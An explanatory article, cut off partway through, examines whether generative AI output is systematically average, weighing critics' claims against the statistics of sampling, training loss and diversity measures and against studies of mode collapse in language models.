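# Are the outputs of generative AI systematically average, and what does that mean for creative quality?

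## What does it mean to call generated work average?

Generative AI is software that learns statistical patterns from work people have made and then produces new work on request. Language models, the kind behind ChatGPT and Claude, produce text, and image generators such as Stable Diffusion produce pictures. Both learn from enormous collections, which for Stable Diffusion included billions of captioned images. Since chatbots reached the general public in late 2022, a persistent complaint has been that software that learns from everybody can only produce a sort of average of everybody. Some people mean this as a statistical claim, others as an insult, and many as both.

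The best-known version of this claim comes from the science fiction writer Ted Chiang, in "Why A.I. Isn't Going to Make Art", an essay in *The New Yorker* in August 2024. Chiang argues that a ten-thousand-word story takes something like ten thousand choices, and that a hundred-word request supplies only a small part of them, so the software has to fill in the rest. By default, he says, it uses "an average of the choices that other writers have made", which he calls "the least interesting choices possible". *Evidence Against LLM Homogenization in Creative Writing*, a class project by Ghods, Liu and colleagues, quotes the passage as an example of a folk theory that casual users find intuitive and experts find suspicious.

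The filmmaker and essayist Hito Steyerl had already criticised generated images as average in *Mean Images*, a 2023 essay in *New Left Review*. Steyerl calls them "hallucinated mediocrity" and says they represent the norm by "signalling the mean". The title plays on several senses of "mean", including shabby, nasty and statistically central. Steyerl asked Stable Diffusion for a picture of Hito Steyerl and took the unflattering result as an approximation of how society sees its subject, once the software has filtered the internet's photographs. But Steyerl also observes that generated images converge on extremes, such as anorexic body ideals. The average body is not anorexic, so an arithmetic average of bodies can't explain this convergence.

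Similar phrases have spread well beyond art criticism. In Axios' *AI is changing how we write and speak* (2026), the linguist Emily Bender warns that people who aim for a ChatGPT level of polish end up at the "LinkedIn average". Stephen Downes, who writes about learning and technology, speaks of "regression to the mediocre". Which of these descriptions could be literally true depends on how the software generates a sentence.

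### How a text generator works

A language model is a very large formula that takes in a stretch of text and returns a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The formula gives each candidate token a score, and a fixed rule turns the scores into probabilities by raising the number *e* to the power of each score, then dividing by the sum of these results over all the candidates. The probabilities are therefore all positive and add up to 1.

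Lecturers at Stanford University teach generation as a loop. The software computes the probability of each possible next word given the text so far, picks one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats. The text starts as the user's prompt, so every probability depends on the prompt. A request for a metaphor about time leads to different probabilities than a request for a metaphor about time in a dentist's newsletter. The model's distribution (its full set of probabilities) is therefore always relative to a particular prompt.

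Here is a toy case. Somebody asks for a metaphor for time, and the model's distribution over the possible answers is river 0.6, thief 0.3 and glacier 0.1. To make the draw, the software takes a random number between 0 and 1. Anything below 0.6 gives a river, anything from 0.6 to 0.9 a thief, and the rest a glacier. Say the number is 0.71. The answer is a thief, the word "thief" joins the text, and words about pockets and robbery become more probable in the next round while currents and riverbanks sink. A single early draw steers most of what follows. (A setting, temperature, can sharpen or flatten the probabilities before the draw.)

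In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. By far the largest group of answers centred on a river.

The probabilities come from training, which runs in stages. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents all of them for an open family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. In pretraining, the developers adjust the model until it predicts the next word well across as many as 5.9 trillion tokens, many of them from the web and academic papers. Two shorter rounds on more specialised text follow. The result is a base model, which can only continue a text. Post-training turns it into an assistant through supervised fine-tuning on example answers, preference training on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning, in which answers earn rewards and well-rewarded answers become more probable.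 Image generators are built differently, but they also learn a distribution, in their case over pictures given a caption, and draw from it.

### Mean, mode and draw

Chiang's word "average" most naturally suggests a mean, the sum of some values divided by how many there are. We can calculate a mean for incomes but not for words. If we number the metaphors, with river as 1, thief as 2 and glacier as 3, the mean is 1.5, which is halfway between river and thief and corresponds to no metaphor. If we swap the numbers for river and thief, the mean becomes 1.8. Because the mean depends on an arbitrary numbering, it isn't a property of the metaphors, so a text generator cannot be returning the mean of its options.

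It could return the mode, the single most probable item. In the toy case the mode is the river, so software that always chose the mode would give a river to everyone who asked. Cohen (2023), in *Can Engineered Writing Ever Be Great?*, describes a simple language model that works this way, picking "the most common word that follows the prior word", which leads to monotony. Cohen adds that ChatGPT differs by allowing less common words. Downes similarly explains "regression to the mediocre" as the result of a system built to offer the most common or likely response. Both are describing a mode, even if the terms around their explanations suggest a mean.

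The third possibility is a draw, one item picked at random according to the probabilities. Ten draws from the toy distribution give about six rivers, three thieves and one glacier. That exact split occurs only around one time in ten, though, and 35% of sets of ten contain no glacier. A perfectly faithful generator can therefore look narrower than it is to anyone who sees only a handful of its outputs.

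Small samples also help to explain why the argument persists. A person who asks once sees a river with probability 0.6 if the software samples its answers at random, and with certainty if it always gives the most likely one, so seeing one river isn't enough to tell which it does. A thousand answers to the same prompt would make the difference obvious.

### Typical pieces, narrow sets and middling quality

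With those distinctions in hand, the charge splits into three claims that people tend to run together.

One meaning is that each piece is typical, or close to what is common in the relevant body of work. A river metaphor, for example, is typical. This is a claim about frequency, and it can be checked on a single text by comparing it with a body of human writing, if there is some agreement about which body is relevant. The blogger Chris Krycho makes this complaint in *Reversion to the Mean* about an AI system's editorial advice, which would have made a personal post more like the ordinary writing on the platforms Medium and dev.to.

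A different claim is that a set of generated pieces is less varied than a set people would have made. Suppose that a thousand people, asked for a metaphor, would split 60%, 30% and 10% between river, thief and glacier. A model with the same distribution produces mostly typical pieces, but its set is as varied as theirs. If another model produces a glacier every time, each piece is unusual by human standards and the set has no variety. Evidence that the pieces are typical is therefore not evidence that the set is narrow, or vice versa. Showing that a set is narrow requires many outputs to the same prompt and a comparable set of human answers.

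A writer can choose a common comparison and still write a good line, as Marcus Aurelius did when he compared time to a river and Milton did when he called it a thief. Readers have to judge whether a line is good, preferably by comparing generated and human lines side by side without labels. In some trades, customers want the usual approach, and Downes argues that this is probably true of software. Chiang moves directly from "average" to "least interesting," and Steyerl makes the same move in the phrase "hallucinated mediocrity." Both may be right, but their judgments of quality need separate support.

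An argument about the quality of generated work doesn't have to mention variety. The Times Higher Education opinion piece *Faculty are right that AI output is mediocre. They're wrong about why* blames the user, arguing that mediocre thinkers get mediocre work out of the tool and cannot recognise how far it falls short of excellent work. The article's evidence for the tool's own ability is its scores on the bar exam and on clinical reasoning tests. Those tests have better and worse answers in a fairly strict sense, so the scores don't settle much about prose.

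Chiang also has an objection about authorship, which is separate from the question of whether generated work is average. In a conversation with Erickson (2025), *Artistic Context, GenAI, and the Dilution of Intention*, he describes art as concentrated intention and generative AI as "small inputs and big outputs", and so a dilution of that intention. He asks the listener to imagine a machine that makes a deeply moving picture at every press of a button. He doubts that anyone could respond to each one with rapture, because part of a picture's value lies in knowing how it came about. On this view, generated work could be varied, surprising and skilful and still fall short as art.

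### Measuring variety

The claim about sets needs numbers most, and the toy distribution shows how to calculate them. If we draw two metaphors independently, the chance that both are rivers is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, that both are thieves is 0.09, and that both are glaciers is 0.01. The total chance that the two match is 0.46. It would be 1 if every answer were a river, and it falls as the answers spread out.

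A probability of 0.46 is hard to picture, so researchers often convert it into an effective number, which is the number of equally common alternatives that would give the same variety. With two equally common metaphors, two outputs match half the time, and with three they match a third of the time, so the effective number is one divided by the probability of a match. Here that is 1/0.46, or about 2.2. The list has three metaphors, but the glacier hardly ever appears, so the variety is only slightly greater than that of two equally common ones.

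*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) uses a second formula for the effective number, the exponential of Shannon entropy, which measures how uncertain the next draw is. This formula gives more weight to rare items. On the toy distribution it gives about 2.5, so two studies can report different effective numbers for identical data.

| Distribution (river, thief, glacier) | Chance that two draws coincide | Effective number (from coincidence) | Effective number (from entropy) |
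|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.8, 0.15, 0.05 | 0.67 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.46 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| one third each | 0.33 | 3 | 3 |

If people's answers followed the third row and a model's followed the second, the model would have lost variety even though it could still produce every metaphor on the list. This loss of variety is usually called mode collapse, and it's a matter of degree.

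Any such count depends on which answers are treated as the same. Splitting the thieves evenly into burglars and pickpockets would raise the effective number from 2.2 to 2.4 with no change in the texts. In real data the effect can be much larger. Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 time metaphors from 15 models and had a language model label what each one compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of the answers, a pickpocket in 16.4% and a glacier in 2.9%. These shares overlap because 132 answers offered several metaphors. The effective number was 6.2 when every metaphor mentioned was counted, and 1.9 among the 617 answers that committed to one. Both figures are correct, but they give very different impressions of how varied the models were.

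Embedding similarity needs no labels. A separate model converts each text into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The similarity of two texts is a score that is close to 1 when their lists point in nearly the same direction. The score for a set is the average over all pairs, and fifty answers make 1,225 pairs. For scale, Jiang and colleagues report that answers paired at random, mostly to unrelated prompts, score between 0.1 and 0.2.

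That figure is easy to misuse, because two people who both write about time will score far above 0.2 however different their ideas are. Schaeffer and colleagues looked at pairs of answers that gave different ideas in response to the same prompt, and half of the pairs scored above roughly 0.7. Ghods and colleagues caution that embedding measures also mix wording with meaning in unknown proportions, so a change of style alone can shift the score a good deal. A dozen stories with unrelated plots but the same narrating voice may therefore score as similar.

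A value on any of these measures is low only in comparison with another. An effective number of 2.2 would be a severe loss of variety if people's own metaphors came to 12, but no loss if theirs also came to 2.2. Schaeffer and colleagues make this point most strongly, arguing that a similarity score doesn't measure homogeneity unless there is something suitable to compare it to.

### Regression toward the mean

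One more piece of statistical vocabulary turns up constantly in this debate. In 1886 Francis Galton published a study of the heights of 205 couples and their 928 grown children. When a couple's combined height stood three inches above the average, their children stood only about two inches above it, and the children of short couples were likewise closer to the middle than their parents. Galton called this regression towards mediocrity, where "mediocrity" simply meant the middle. (Steyerl brings up Galton too, but for something else: the composite photographs of the 1880s, in which Galton laid portraits on top of one another to get a blurred "type". Photographs, unlike words, do have a mean.)

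Galton's regression doesn't make a population more uniform. The children varied in height about as much as their parents' generation, because some children of couples of ordinary height grew up very tall or very short and refilled the extremes. The effect also works in reverse, since the parents of the tallest children were, on average, closer to the middle than those children were. It appears whenever two quantities are imperfectly correlated and someone selects extreme cases of one of them.

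Critics who call generated work average usually mean that a whole body of work loses variety. *Variance reduction in output from generative AI* (Xie and Xie, 2025) defines this as a shrinking of the output's variance (its spread around the mean) relative to the real world. Galton's data contain a version of this. If a registrar recorded each child's height as the height predicted from the parents' heights, the list would be only about half as spread out as the children's real heights. The spread shrinks because the registrar recorded predictions instead of actual heights.

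Xie and Xie's main numerical example is of this sort. They had ChatGPT predict the 2004 incomes of 6,041 people in an American survey. When they supplied only age, race and gender, the predictions varied far less than the real incomes, since people with the same description got nearly the same figure. Adding occupation and then past income brought back more of the spread. But they had asked for predictions, and the safest prediction for a group is a figure near its middle. Drawing at random from the real incomes of people who fit each description would have preserved the spread but doubled the average squared error. Xie and Xie use the same phrase for text. They acknowledge that text has no direct mean or variance to compute, so they measure how similar the generated texts are to one another.

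## Does sampling from a learned distribution pull work toward the mean?

Xie and Xie report that ChatGPT's answers varied too little, and they call this loss of variety an inevitable result of how generative AI works. If they are right, it will affect every future model as well as the one they tried. Unlike most critics who call generated work average, they give reasons that readers can check. The *Chinese Journal of Sociology* has since accepted their paper under the title *When artificial intelligence makes everything similar* (2026).

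Xie and Xie first argue that people vary without limit, because genes, families and life histories all differ, while a model has a finite number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in its formula). Training therefore has to treat similar cases as if they were the same, which loses what made each case different. The journal version attributes this loss to finite training data instead. They then argue that developers aim for average accuracy, which favours the middle of any group. Finally, they point to decoding, the step that turns probabilities into words. Developers often set the temperature below 1, which shifts probability toward words that were already likely, and many systems also discard all but the most probable candidates before sampling.

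Each of these premises is at least partly true. It doesn't follow that a loss of variety is inevitable.

### Two tests with rising levels of detail

Their evidence comes from two tests of ChatGPT. In the income test, the predictions spread out as the prompts became more detailed, but they still leaned toward the middle at the most detailed level.

The other test, by Xie and Xie, used text. They had ChatGPT write new versions of 2,000 randomly chosen scientific abstracts, using prompts at four levels of detail. The least detailed prompt gave only the paper's subject, the next the title, the third a summary of the abstract, and the last the full abstract with a request to refine it. The abstracts written from the subject alone were the most alike, as measured by embedding similarity. More detailed prompts produced more varied abstracts, but only those based on the full abstract came close to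 the variety of the originals.

The full-abstract condition is close to copying, so nearly all the variety in its results came from the researchers who wrote the originals. The argument depends on the sparse conditions, because there ChatGPT had to supply most of the content.

### What the training score rewards

"Average accuracy" can be measured in several ways, and the best way to guess depends on the measure. Suppose someone has to guess the next answer in a stack of human metaphors for time, split 60%, 30% and 10% between river, thief and glacier as before. If the score counts exact hits, the best policy is to guess river every time, which succeeds 60% of the time, compared with 46% for guessing at random in the true proportions. If the answers are numbers and the score is squared distance from the truth, the best policy is to guess the mean every time.

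Pretraining uses a different measure of error, called cross-entropy loss. The model gives a probability to every possible next word, and the loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave the word that actually came next. A probability of 0.6 gives a loss of 0.51, and a probability of 0.1 gives a loss of 2.30. As the probability approaches zero, the loss grows without limit. Training adjusts the parameters to make the average loss as low as possible.

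For the metaphors, the average cost is the sum, over the three answers, of the human share times the cost of the model's probability:

| Model's probabilities (river, thief, glacier) | Average cost | Excess over the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 (the human shares) | 0.898 | 0 |
| 0.8, 0.15, 0.05 | 1.003 | 0.105 |
| one third each | 1.099 | 0.201 |
| 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 1.854 | 0.956 |

The model that matches the human shares has the lowest loss, whatever those shares are. The excess in the last column is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the human distribution to the model's. It is the sum of *p* × ln(*p*/*q*) over all possible answers, where *p* is the human probability of an answer and *q* is the model's. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical.

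Training rewards a language model for average accuracy over its training examples. The model scores best by matching the whole distribution of human answers, including the rare ones, and samples from that distribution are as varied as what people wrote. A model that always completed "Time is a" with "river" would incur an infinite loss whenever the training text had "thief" instead.

Limited capacity doesn't change this in the way Xie and Xie suggest. Suppose there are two equally common kinds of request. People choose a river metaphor 90% of the time and a thief metaphor 10% of the time for the first kind, and do the reverse for the second. A model too small to tell the requests apart minimizes its training loss by giving each metaphor a probability of one half. The chance that two answers to the same request match is then 0.5, compared with 0.82 for people. The model's answers to each request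 are therefore more varied than people's, and across both kinds it still produces rivers half the time, as people do. It has lost the link between request and answer, which supports Xie and Xie's worry that individuals disappear from the output, but this doesn't make the output more uniform.

This leaves decoding, which does narrow the output whenever the temperature is below 1 or the system discards unlikely words, but a developer can change those settings. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) includes the belief that models regress to the mean. Lin argues that people who believe this confuse the distribution a model has learned with the samples it produces under particular settings, and so treat bland output as a mathematical necessity when it is "a product choice".

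### Why detail in the prompt shouldn't matter

Xie and Xie explain their two tests with the law of total variance. Under this law, the total variance of a population divided into groups, here one for each prompt, equals the variance between the groups' averages plus the average variance within the groups. Xie and Xie reason that a more detailed prompt adds a lot of variance between groups and removes only a little within them, so the total rises.

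For a model that draws faithfully from the human distribution, however, the two changes cancel exactly. In a made-up population where equal shares of people earn 20, 40, 60 and 80 thousand dollars, the mean is 50 and the variance is 500, measuring income in thousands. If everyone earning 20 or 40 works in one occupation and everyone earning 60 or 80 works in another, the group averages are 30 and 70. The variance is then 400 between the groups and 100 within each. The total is still 500, because sorting people into groups doesn't change anyone's income.

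| What the prompt contains | Faithful draws: between + within | Always the group's mean | Draws with half the real spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0 + 500 = 500 | 0 | 125 |
| occupation | 400 + 100 = 500 | 400 | 425 |
| enough to fix the income | 500 + 0 = 500 | 500 | 500 |

Only the faithful column stays the same from top to bottom. In the other two columns the total grows with detail, as it did in both of Xie and Xie's tests. Growth of this kind therefore shows that the answers to each single prompt were too narrow. (In principle, the groups' averages could also sit too close together, but a prompt that gives only a paper's subject leaves most of the variety inside each group.)

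The same reasoning applies to text, where there is no variance to calculate. If people choose each prompt as often as it fits real human work, and a faithful model answers it, the output is a draw from the distribution of all human work. This is true however specific the prompts are and whichever measure of variety a researcher uses.

In the income test, Xie and Xie asked for predictions, so the narrow answers mostly reflect the request. The abstract test involved no such request. Its result is good evidence that ChatGPT's abstracts on a given subject were more alike than researchers' own, at least by an embedding measure that mixes style with content. But it covers only one model's answers, and it can't establish that sampling from a learned distribution makes outputs more alike.

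In a follow-up by a team that includes both Xies, *Evaluating the statistical realism of LLM-generated social science data* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2026), the results were similar. The study compared generated data with seven real datasets on subjects such as marriage, health and attitudes. When the prompts contained little detail, the models reduced the variety of real people to simplified types. But the preliminary results also indicate that training on data from the relevant field makes the generated populations more realistic, which suggests that the loss of variety is not inevitable.

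### Models are not faithful samplers

Low temperature doesn't fully explain the lack of variety, because the models that researchers have tested still vary less than people do at a temperature of 1, which leaves a model's probabilities unchanged. *CogGym* (2026), a comparison of human and machine cognition, repeatedly put the same questions to several models at this temperature and compared the spread of their answers with the spread across human participants. GPT-5.2 reached 72% of human variability, Gemini 3.1 Pro 38%, Gemma 4 14% and Claude Opus 10%. The shortfall appeared even in models that tracked the average human answer reasonably well.

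The contrast is starker in word association experiments, where a person sees a cue word and replies with the first word that comes to mind. *Modeling the human lexicon under temperature variations* (2026) found that people gave an average of 38.4 different responses per cue, while a Mistral model gave 14.5, a Llama model 6.8 and a Qwen model 1.4. The Qwen model usually repeated the same one or two very conventional answers to each cue.

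*Sampling More, Getting Less* (Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined next-word probabilities in 14 models. A few acceptable words tended to have most of the probability. Many other acceptable words were in a long tail of tiny probabilities, along with words that made no sense. In the paper's simplest example, GPT-5.5 repeatedly answered Valparaíso, Chile, when asked for a random city anywhere in the world.

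Random sampling doesn't itself pull work toward the mean, because it follows the probabilities the model gives it. The trouble is that those probabilities are too concentrated on likely outputs. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (Fortier, Chen and West, 2026) finds signs of this even in base models. *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* (2026) measured how much 67 linguistic features vary in generated and human texts. In four of the five kinds of writing and speech, the models mostly varied less than people did, but in spoken English they varied more.

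### How much variety can a small error cost?

No real model matches its target exactly. In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) prove a limit on how much a small mismatch can distort variety. They measure variety by the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt match, which was 0.46 for the human metaphors. The model's chance differs from the target's by at most the square root of the KL divergence from the target to the model.

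The chance of a coincidence is an average over pairs of answers, where a matching pair scores 1 and any other pair scores 0. Two distributions over pairs can't give averages that differ by more than their total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. Pinsker's inequality caps this distance at the square root of half the KL divergence. Pairs of independent answers have twice the divergence of single answers, so the chances of a coincidence differ by at most the square root of the single-answer divergence. The proof also works when the score is a degree of similarity between 0 and 1, so it covers texts that are alike but not identical.

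In the metaphor example, the model with probabilities 0.8, 0.15 and 0.05 has a coincidence chance of 0.665, which is 0.205 above the human figure. Its divergence is 0.105, whose square root is 0.32, so the gap is well within the theorem's bound. This divergence is also the excess loss that training reduces. If training brings the loss to its minimum, the model's variety must match the human level.

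The theorem limits the size of the error but not its direction. To find what determines the direction, Skobelev and colleagues consider training the same model many times on fresh samples of data. Each run gives some words too much probability by chance, and this variation makes coincidences more likely on average. Any error shared by all the runs also makes coincidences more likely, by an amount equal to its squared size. The remaining term narrows the output further if the shared error favours words that are already common in the target, but if it favours rare words, the term is negative and can outweigh the other two.

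For example, suppose an untrained model gives each of the three metaphors a probability of one third. The squared error raises the chance that two outputs use the same metaphor by 0.127, but the remaining term lowers it by 0.253, so the chance falls from 0.46 to 0.33. The model's outputs are too varied because it hasn't yet learned that the river metaphor is popular.

### Three experiments on fitting a target

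Skobelev and colleagues tested this first on artificial languages, where they knew the true probabilities. They trained 100 small models at each of 100 sample sizes, or 10,000 models per language. In one language of 1,024 tokens, the models started from random settings. They were too varied with the least data, 32,000 sequences, but too narrow over most of the range up to a million. In another language, the models had first learned to favour 32 common tokens, and after 500 training examples a coincidence was about four and a half times as likely as it should have been. Most of that excess came from the scatter between runs. The narrowing in these experiments thus comes largely from too little data and shrinks as the data grow. This gives some support to the journal version of Xie and Xie's first premise.

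The other experiments used human data and four small open models that developers had already turned into assistants. Each survey prompt described a person (decade, age, region and so on), asked an opinion question and listed the options. The researchers used the model's probability for each option to calculate the chance that two of its answers agree, then divided this by the chance that two real respondents from the same group agree. A ratio of 1 means the model's answers vary as much as people's, and a ratio of 2 means the model gives half the effective number of answers. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on real responses to the General Social Survey, the World Values Survey and the American National Election Studies.

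The programming experiment used CodeNet, a collection of solutions that people submitted to programming problems. Hardly any two complete programs are identical, so here the researchers scored how similar the programs' structures were. The table gives the median ratios before and after fine-tuning on all the available data.

| Model | General Social Survey | World Values Survey | American National Election Studies | CodeNet |
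|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 2.11 → 1.00 | 2.42 → 1.00 | 2.05 → 0.99 | 1.04 → 0.97 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 2.28 → 1.01 | 2.92 → 1.01 | 2.53 → 1.01 | 1.64 → 0.97 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 0.99 → 0.99 | 1.04 → 1.02 | 1.10 → 1.01 | 0.74 → 0.92 |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 1.61 → 1.00 | 2.02 → 1.01 | 1.77 → 1.01 | 0.84 → 1.00 |

On the surveys, three of the four models began with a third to two thirds of human variety. The fourth, Qwen 3.5 2B, began with a ratio of model to human variety close to 1, but a small amount of fine-tuning pushed its ratio on the General Social Survey up to 2.22. Beyond roughly 3,000 training examples, all twelve combinations of model and survey stayed within 10% of 1. Memorization could explain part of this, since the human figures included the people whose answers served as training data. But for respondents whose answers were not used to train the models or monitor the training, the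 final ratios were still between 1.03 and 1.08.

The evidence that models can err toward too much variety is weaker for CodeNet than for the artificial languages. Both Qwen models look too varied before fine-tuning, but the comparison covers only programs that Python can read, and at that stage just 43% of the smaller model's programs and 13.5% of the larger one's qualified. The models' default generation settings also differed.

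Together, the surveys are the most direct answer to the claim that a pull toward the mean is inevitable. Models with a fixed number of parameters, trained on finite data, gave answers as varied as people's once they had enough examples of the right kind. However, each survey answer is a single letter, which is much simpler than a creative work. Companies also usually train chatbots to give answers that raters like, not to reproduce the spread of a population's answers, so even a perfectly trained chatbot could give a narrower range of answers than people do.

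### Small errors in long texts

The theorem constrains a story much less than a survey answer, because divergence adds up over the words of a text. Suppose a model's divergence is 0.01 per word, about a tenth of the error in the 0.8, 0.15, 0.05 example. Over 500 words the total is 5, and the theorem's limit is its square root, 2.2. Two probabilities can't differ by more than 1, so at this rate the theorem rules out nothing for texts longer than 100 words. Skobelev and colleagues acknowledge the problem but didn't estimate the total divergence for the CodeNet programs, which can run to hundreds of tokens.

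Small losses of variety can also compound. Suppose a text involves ten independent choices, each like the choice of metaphor. If people make the choices, the effective number of different texts is about 2,400, which is roughly 2.17 multiplied by itself ten times. If the model with probabilities 0.8, 0.15 and 0.05 makes them, it is about 59. The model loses about a third of the effective options at each step, but 97% of them over ten steps. In a related result, Banayeeanzade and colleagues prove that when a rule keeps only the top-ranked words, the share of acceptable texts a model can still reach shrinks exponentially with the number of steps at which good and bad words are mixed together.

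A model can therefore have a nearly perfect training score per word and still write noticeably similar stories. This is probably the best remaining argument for expecting generated work to be narrow. But it isn't an argument from sampling, and it doesn't show that the work will be too narrow rather than too varied, because small errors toward too much variety multiply in the same way.

### Lost information in advertising ideas

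Keon, Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Galton's Law of Mediocrity*, apply the idea of regression to creative work. They took 1,045 advertising ideas from a database and had six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, cut each one by about 35%, 70% and 95%. The models then expanded the shortest version of each idea to its original length in three steps. The temperature was 0.7 throughout.

One idea used "tree people", camouflaged actors who stand among parked cars and startle passers-by, to show that a car's sensors notice what a driver can't. Cut by 95%, it became "Car sensors detect what you can't see." The researchers also tracked which distinctive features survived the cuts in a sample of 25 ads. On a scale from 0 to 1, slogans still scored 0.83 at the shortest length, while metaphors fell to 0.33 and emotional touches to 0.28.

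The regenerated ads were about as far from the originals as the one-line versions were, with embedding similarity between 0.22 and 0.29. Keon and colleagues interpret this as a drift toward mediocrity.

But the models never saw the originals when they expanded the ads. Nobody could work out from a line about car sensors that the original had people dressed as trees, so a first-rate human copywriter given the same line would write a different ad and score just as badly. Similarity to the original therefore measures how much information the cutting removed. A second part of the experiment supports this reading, because similarity rose to between 0.30 and 0.43 when the researchers gave the models three or four short phrases from the original.

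The choice of ads also matters, because the researchers picked a database whose ideas stood out for their creative richness. Selecting extreme cases leads to Galton's regression toward the mean, so any new ad written from a one-line summary should, on average, be less striking than the original, whoever writes it.

Across the full set of regenerated ads, phrases such as "whisper secrets" and "endless possibilities" recurred for very different products, which suggests averaging, or at least sameness. In a sample of 100, 71% of the new ideas were metaphors, many about nature, mystery or spirituality. Missing information explains why a model has to invent something, but not why it invents the same thing for a tea and a documentary. Finding out how far this goes beyond human habit would require giving copywriters the same one-line briefs and counting the clichés in their ads.

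### What a faithful sampler would give

Even a model that perfectly reproduced the distribution of human work would mostly produce typical work, because most human work is typical. If asked for a metaphor about time, it would usually offer a river, as most people would. Some of the averageness people complain about would therefore remain even if the training, settings and prompt had no flaws.

This claim is weaker than Chiang's "average of the choices that other writers have made". Suppose that at each point in a story the most common choice has a probability of 0.6. A faithful sampler that makes ten such choices independently will pick the most common option all ten times in only about 0.6% of cases. Over Chiang's ten thousand choices, it would make about four thousand less common ones, as would the human writers it learned from. A story made entirely of the most common choices would be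 very unusual by human standards.

Excellent work would also be as rare as it is in human writing. If one human story in a thousand is outstanding, one generated story in a thousand would be too, and a reader who asks for ten would have about a 1% chance of getting an outstanding one.

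## How alike are the texts that language models write?

A model that sampled faithfully from human writing would produce texts as varied as people's. Real models mostly vary less than people do on word associations and survey questions, but those answers are only a word or a letter long. Complaints about average writing are usually about stories, slogans and advice. Two stories are almost never identical, so researchers have to decide what counts as alike before they can measure it, and much of the dispute in this field is about that choice.

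### Fifty answers to each of a hundred requests

The best-known evidence comes from the Artificial Hivemind study. Jiang and colleagues collected about 26,000 requests from real chatbot conversations, choosing ones that have many acceptable answers, such as a motto or a product description. For the main experiment, they picked 100 of these and had 25 models answer each one 50 times, for a total of 125,000 answers. The temperature was 1, but the software also excluded the least likely tokens at each step.

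In 79% of the combinations of model and request, the average embedding similarity between pairs of the 50 answers exceeded 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as close, with averages from 0.71 to 0.82 depending on the pair of models. DeepSeek-V3, from a Chinese company, and GPT-4o, from an American one, had an average similarity of 0.81. When asked to describe a line of slim iPhone cases, both used the phrases "Elevate your iPhone with our" and "with bold, eye-catching". Two Qwen models, both from Alibaba, gave an identical nine-word motto for a page about success and wealth.

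The best-known example is the metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues reduced the embeddings of all 1,250 answers to two dimensions and plotted them. The plot showed a large group of answers that compared time to a river and a smaller group that compared it to a weaver. The 2025 version of the paper described these as "just two primary clusters". If 25 models produced only two ideas, their answers would be remarkably similar.

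### Two clusters, or a river and a long tail

Schaeffer and colleagues reexamined this evidence in September 2026 and found that it did not support the two clusters. Plotting embeddings in two dimensions discards information. In their own set of answers from 15 newer models, the two plotted dimensions captured only 25% to 41% of the variation, depending on the topic and the embedding model. Clustering algorithms run on the full embeddings found many more than two groups.

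Their labels, which need no embeddings, give the same result. The river appeared in 80.5% of the new answers, but the weaver appeared in only 13.6%, behind the sculptor and the pickpocket. Many less common images followed, including fires, trains, candles and calligraphers. In the 2,150 answers that Jiang and colleagues shared from 43 of their models, the river's share was 90.2%, the thief came second with 4.5%, and weaving had 3.3%.

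Even with this correction, the models don't look varied, since a set in which nine metaphors in ten are rivers is more concentrated than one split equally between two clusters. The correction is mainly of practical importance because the models already produce rarer metaphors now and then. If they could produce only two, getting a third would mean changing the models.

Generalising from the river metaphor for time would also overstate how alike models' answers are on most of the other topics tested. Schaeffer and colleagues chose these eleven topics in advance, including love, silence, travel and the Internet, and asked models for a metaphor about each. Answers about time were the least varied of the twelve within a single model, and the third least varied with all the models pooled.

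### How high is a similarity of 0.8?

Answers to unrelated requests are a poor baseline for the similarity scores, because two answers to the same request score high even when their ideas differ. Schaeffer and colleagues sorted the Hivemind answers by idea in two ways, with a clustering algorithm and with a language model that read the texts. Among pairs with different ideas, 32% scored above 0.8 when the algorithm did the sorting, and 20% did when the language model did it. A score above 0.8 therefore doesn't show that two answers share an idea.

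Models do repeat themselves, though less than the comparison with unrelated requests suggests. In the Hivemind data, 61.2% of pairs of answers to the same request had a similarity above 0.8, even in a rerun with a sampling rule designed for variety. That is roughly two to three times the rate among pairs with different ideas. The new answers had an average similarity of about 0.805 within a model, in line with the original measurement.

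The same reanalysis deals with another Hivemind result. Jiang and colleagues pooled the 1,250 answers to each request, picked out the 50 most similar, and counted how many models had written them. The average was about eight. It would be one if the models had completely separate styles, and about 22 if the model's identity made no difference. Nobody knows what the count would be for 25 human authors with 50 attempts each.

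The bigger gap is that neither study has human answers to the same requests. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect some through crowdsourcing, but left them out because they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions. The river is one of the oldest human metaphors for time, which they trace back to the Greek philosopher Heraclitus, so a model that gives the answer "river" nine times in ten could be collapsing onto one idea or copying people's habits fairly well.

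Jiang and colleagues revised their paper in October 2026. The caption of the time plot now refers to "two visually prominent regions" in a two-dimensional projection, and the text warns that the similarity of unrelated answers is "not a matched baseline". The revision also counts sampling methods as an important part of the solution, whereas the earlier version looked to training. It keeps the 79% figure, the range from 0.71 to 0.82 and the name Artificial Hivemind. These figures are good evidence of repetition but weak evidence about how models compare with people.

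### Human stories from the same prompts

D K and Hatzel (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, took human stories from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where users write stories based on ideas that other users post. They chose 44 prompts, each with two stories of 200 to 300 words that had at least 100 upvotes. The two stories went up within 15 minutes of each other, so the later author had little chance to read the earlier story. Ten models then each wrote two stories for every prompt.

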